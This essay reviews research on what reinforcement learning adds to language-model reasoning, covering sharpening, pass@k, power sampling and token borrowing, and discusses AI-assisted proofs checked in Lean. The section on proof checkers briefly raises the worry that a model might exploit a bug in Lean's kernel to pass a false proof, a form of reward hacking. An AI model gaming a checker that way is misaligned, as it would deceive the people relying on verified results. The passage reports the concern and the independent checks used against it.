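Shanahan considered an earlier version of this problem, when further training usually meant feedback from human raters. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and the other half reviles. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. If raters then reward politically neutral answers, the model will write something like "well-known politician". On Shanahan's account, the user is still asking which words are likely to come next,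 but only among those that users and raters would approve of. He describes the result as a "slightly skewed" model of human language, equivalent to a base model trained on a corpus with enough added text by raters and users to outweigh the continuations they dislike.

Shanahan also imagines the reverse case, in which an astronomical number of raters train a network from scratch. The network produces random tokens at first, and the raters reward the occasional meaningful fragment. After an immensely long time, the network would be about as capable as one trained on text in the usual way. He concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced.

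An automatic checker rewards something different. It gives a text y, written in answer to a problem x, a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then tries to maximise the average reward,

J = Σ P(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all texts the model could write, and developers average the result over many problems. Human taste does not appear in this formula. Two chains of thought that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one reads like a textbook and the other like nonsense.

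Shanahan's equivalence still holds formally. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. If training worked perfectly and changed nothing else, each correct response would become ten times as likely and the wrong ones would disappear. The trained model would then have the same distribution as a corpus of the base model's correct responses. But no person wrote that corpus, and any distribution is the distribution of some corpus, so the equivalence no longer ties the model to human writing.

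Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In 16 attempts, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model used 3.2 and typically started with "Alright, I have this problem". The trained model also used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3, and its solutions were twice as long.

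Few published solutions look like that, so the trained model is a poor guide to how people would continue the page. The weak statistical account still holds, because it requires only a learned distribution over text from any source. Shanahan's description of a prompt as a question about the statistics of public writing fits base models much better than models like this one.

### One attempt and many attempts

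A model's output distribution can move away from human text without the model gaining new abilities. According to the sharpening hypothesis, reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability towards solutions that were already likely under the base model, so the trained model finds in one attempt what the base model would have found in several.

To test this, researchers count a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the problem is

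1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes the rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy in a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving them is about 96%, while the trained model's is about 50% because it never solves the second.

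Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of open models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another case, training raised accuracy in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

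With so many attempts, a model may reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one chain was correct. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a series of tests.

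Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how unlikely the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The perplexity of a text is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. The trained model's solutions had a low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model tended to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's distribution already contained the trained model's solutions.

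This part of the evidence is thin. It comes from 16 solutions by each model to each of two problems, and an average can obscure a few decisive tokens. If the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.95 each and the other 40 a probability of 0.1 each, the text's perplexity is about 1.15. A text in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. By this measure the first text is more natural for the base model, even though it contains 40 tokens that the model would rarely choose.

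The comparison with many attempts is stronger evidence, but it also has limits. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. The claim that a base model "can already" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, and they used up to about a thousand. They also leave open whether much longer training would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model cannot.

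Another kind of training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A base model trained on chains of thought from a stronger reasoning model solved more problems than the original base model, however many attempts both were allowed. This resembles Shanahan's enlarged corpus, except that a machine wrote the added text.

The sharpening hypothesis does not support the strong statistical account. If a trained model only finds its base model's solutions more reliably, the base model must have been able to produce those solutions, but the number of attempts it needed does not show how it produced them. A base model that applies a sound procedure in one attempt out of fifty and guesses in the rest would give the same results as one that occasionally happens to draw on a similar text from its training data.

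### Power sampling

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, the same benefit should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing texts from the distribution p^α, which raises the base model's probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. With α = 2, a text three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

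This sounds like lowering the temperature, which also raises probabilities to a power. But a low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, and power sampling sharpens the choice between whole texts. Karan and Du show the difference with texts of two tokens. The text "ab" has a probability of 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. (These figures add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but only their ratios matter here.)

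With α = 2, the three weights are 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so power sampling produces "ab" 56% of the time, compared with 44% for ordinary sampling. Low-temperature sampling chooses the first token using the total probability of the texts that start with it, which is 0.40 for "a" and 0.50 for "b". Squaring these gives 0.16 and 0.25, so low-temperature sampling starts with "a", and produces "ab", only 39% of the time. The low temperature makes the most likely text less likely because the two texts that start with "b" are more likely in total than "ab".

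Nobody can calculate p^α directly for long texts, since rescaling would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Monte Carlo method that only compares two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a text.
2. The program picks a position at random, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program compares the new text with the old one and either accepts it or keeps the old one.
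4. It repeats the second and third steps several times.

The probability of accepting a new text x′ in place of the current text x is

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the probability that the model proposes x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. Suppose the current text is "ba" and the model, rewriting from the start with its ordinary probabilities, proposes "ab". The ratio is (0.16 / 0.0625) × (0.25 / 0.40) = 1.6, so the program always accepts. In the opposite direction the ratio is 0.625, and the program accepts 62.5% of the time. After enough rounds, it produces each text as often as p^α requires.

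Karan and Du used α = 4 and built each solution in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rounds of rewriting per block. On typical mathematics problems, the method takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It involves no training or checking of answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics. The last row shows a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only.

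| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming. On MATH500, however, a low temperature alone gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained. Karan and Du's largest margin over reinforcement learning was almost 60 points, in programming with the model Phi-3.5-mini. Part of that margin arose because training the model on mathematics had lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

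Even with a perfect sampler, a likely text can be wrong. In the question about Ana's pencils, the most likely of the three possible chains of thought led to the wrong answer, 18. The table compares power sampling with training that works perfectly and rewards only correct answers.

| Chain's answer | Base model | Power sampling, α = 4 | Perfect reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
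| 14, by multiplying | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 14, by repeated addition | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

Power sampling lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 42% here, because p^α does not depend on whether an answer is correct. A majority vote would still return 14. Karan and Du's method works as well as it does because, on many problems, likely solutions tend to be correct. On problems where likely solutions are wrong, reward training has an advantage that sharpening cannot reproduce.

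### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Hard competition problems may be of that kind. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Reinforcement learning had raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on these problems from 10.00% to 19.32%, and they tried to reproduce this gain by changing how the base model wrote its solutions in various ways.

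Power sampling did not help. It solved 13.75% of the problems from 2025, about the same as greedy decoding (13.33%), and 9.58% of those from 2024, well below greedy decoding (16.67%). On the easier MATH-500 problems, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model. Karan and Du had reported a much larger share on the same set. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues used sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as their baseline, which already includes some of the benefit of a low temperature.

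The failure may also be due more to the sampler than to p^α. On the AIME problems, power sampling nearly doubled the share of solutions that never reached an answer (from 12.2% to 22.4%) and the share that ended in repetition. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the method by rewriting mostly from points where the model's uncertainty jumps, such as the choice between two proof strategies. On the 2026 AIME problems, their version beat low-temperature sampling by 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points across five models. Even Karan and Du's original sampler beat low-temperature sampling in these tests. So sharpening can help on hard problems, although these results don't show that it could match the gain from training.

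Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model choose a few of the tokens. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely next tokens, given the text so far. If they matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model, and if they differed, it used the trained model's choice. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.44%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. The table shows the results of simpler changes.

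| How the solution was written | Correct in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token wherever they differ | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The word "Alright" accounted for about a third of the gain, perhaps because it leads the base model into a more careful style of solution. That part looks like the effect of a changed prompt, much like adding "Let's think step by step". The rest depended on the specific tokens the trained model produced, since the base model's most likely tokens at the same positions added little.

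In the successful solutions to problems that the base model had always failed, three-quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few per cent were words such as "Wait". In one solution, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after the text reached a total of 809, and the base model then wrote that it had to make sure it was not counting anything twice. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.48%.

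These results count against the simplest version of the sharpening hypothesis, since the gain came from a small number of the trained model's choices and not from raising the probability of likely texts. But sparse changes alone do not distinguish training from sharpening. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution also departs from the base model mainly at scattered points of high uncertainty. Training and sharpening differ in which token they favour at those points, and a reward for correct answers can favour one that likelihood alone would not.

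The results do not show that training created new abilities, either. The base model generated 96% of the tokens, and where the two models differed, it may have given the trained model's choice almost as high a probability as its own. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed Yue's main finding, since their base and trained models solved nearly the same share of problems within 256 attempts (61.64% and 61.40%). The combination of the two solved 67.50%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's choices can be useful on problems that it seldom solves when it generates the whole solution.

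All these models are small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most were trained fairly briefly on problems with known answers, so we can't tell from them what happens when a company trains a much larger model for much longer. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, because it requires access to the base model as well as the trained one. If a base model would need 10²⁰ attempts to find a proof, it makes little sense to say that training merely brought out an ability the model already had.

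### The unit distance problem and the Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in research mathematics provide a ready-made test. When a model solves one, its training text cannot have contained the solution, unless someone had already published it and nobody had noticed.

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are *n* points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved it in one go. Bubeck says it had no proof checker, so it had to make the argument valid by itself. The case is therefore unusually good evidence that a model can carry out a long argument without a program correcting each step.

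The proof is weaker evidence of how the model found it. Bubeck told the magazine that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to read, but the company had released a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary can show that an argument is valid, but not which failed approaches the model tried or whether it reached the result by the written steps.

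The Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

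On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. There is no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

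The proof was a joint effort. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the search towards an area where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, though a list of successes does not show how often the same model failed.

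New proofs rule out the version of the statistical account in which a model looks up a finished solution, but they don't rule out approximate retrieval. Kambhampati calls the present "wondrous times" and does not dispute the result on unit distances. He suggests that a model absorbs enough examples of what mathematical steps look like to put together a plausible result, which someone can then verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this view some support, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

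But stitching together a proof takes more than plausible steps, because a single invalid one can ruin it. If "approximate retrieval" includes choosing known results from different fields, adapting them to a new problem and combining them without a mistake, then it covers much of what the logical account was meant to explain. To distinguish the two accounts, Kambhampati would have to specify a problem that such a retriever could not solve. Otherwise the theory, like the weak account, is compatible with every success.

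The proofs also lack the control of an experiment in which researchers leave one combination of operations out of a small model's training data and so know exactly what is missing. Nobody can say how close the nearest text in Claude's training data came to any part of Alpöge's proof.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians could not have read 17 million lines in a day, but computers could check them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed one day after the release. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The communities confirmed four things:

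1. Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself. Every proof must pass a small central program, the kernel, and an error there could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, a form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless asked to. He wrote one of the checkers that the communities used, and it comes with its own formal proof.

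The result is therefore secure, whatever process led to it. For the same reason, we can infer little from its correctness about how reliable Claude's individual steps were. If a model wrote 17 million lines without any checking, and each line had the same independent chance of error, that chance could be no higher than about one in 25 million for the model to have even odds of getting every line right. Claude could be far less reliable than that, because Lean rejects an invalid line and the model can then try another.

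In such a system, the checker guarantees that each step is valid, but something else has to pick the relevant steps. A theorem prover that picked valid lines at random would never reach the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a proof has 50 points with ten valid continuations each, only one of which leads to the proof. Random choices would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and a checker would not help, because it accepts any valid step, useful or not. Claude and Alpöge chose the useful steps. Harman's distinction applies here, since implications are easy to find and the skill lies in knowing which of them to draw.

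A model that works with Lean goes further than Selection-Inference in one respect, because Lean guarantees that every step it accepts is valid. But faithfulness to logic in Shanahan's sense depends on how the model produces a line. Claude might propose a line because it follows logically or because similar lines often occur in Mathlib, and Lean would accept it either way.

### Text prediction as a yardstick of capability

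Researchers could also use perplexity to compare models, by measuring how well each one predicts text that it has not seen.

This would measure capability only if models that predict text better are also better at solving problems. They probably are, because the next line of a program or proof often depends on working something out, and a model that can't work it out will predict that line badly.

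A base model's perplexity does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training nearly doubled the score on competition problems, but the base model's perplexity would be the same before and after, because the base model itself had not changed. The trained model's perplexity could also mislead, because its solutions no longer read like human ones, and it could become worse at predicting what people write while it becomes better at mathematics.
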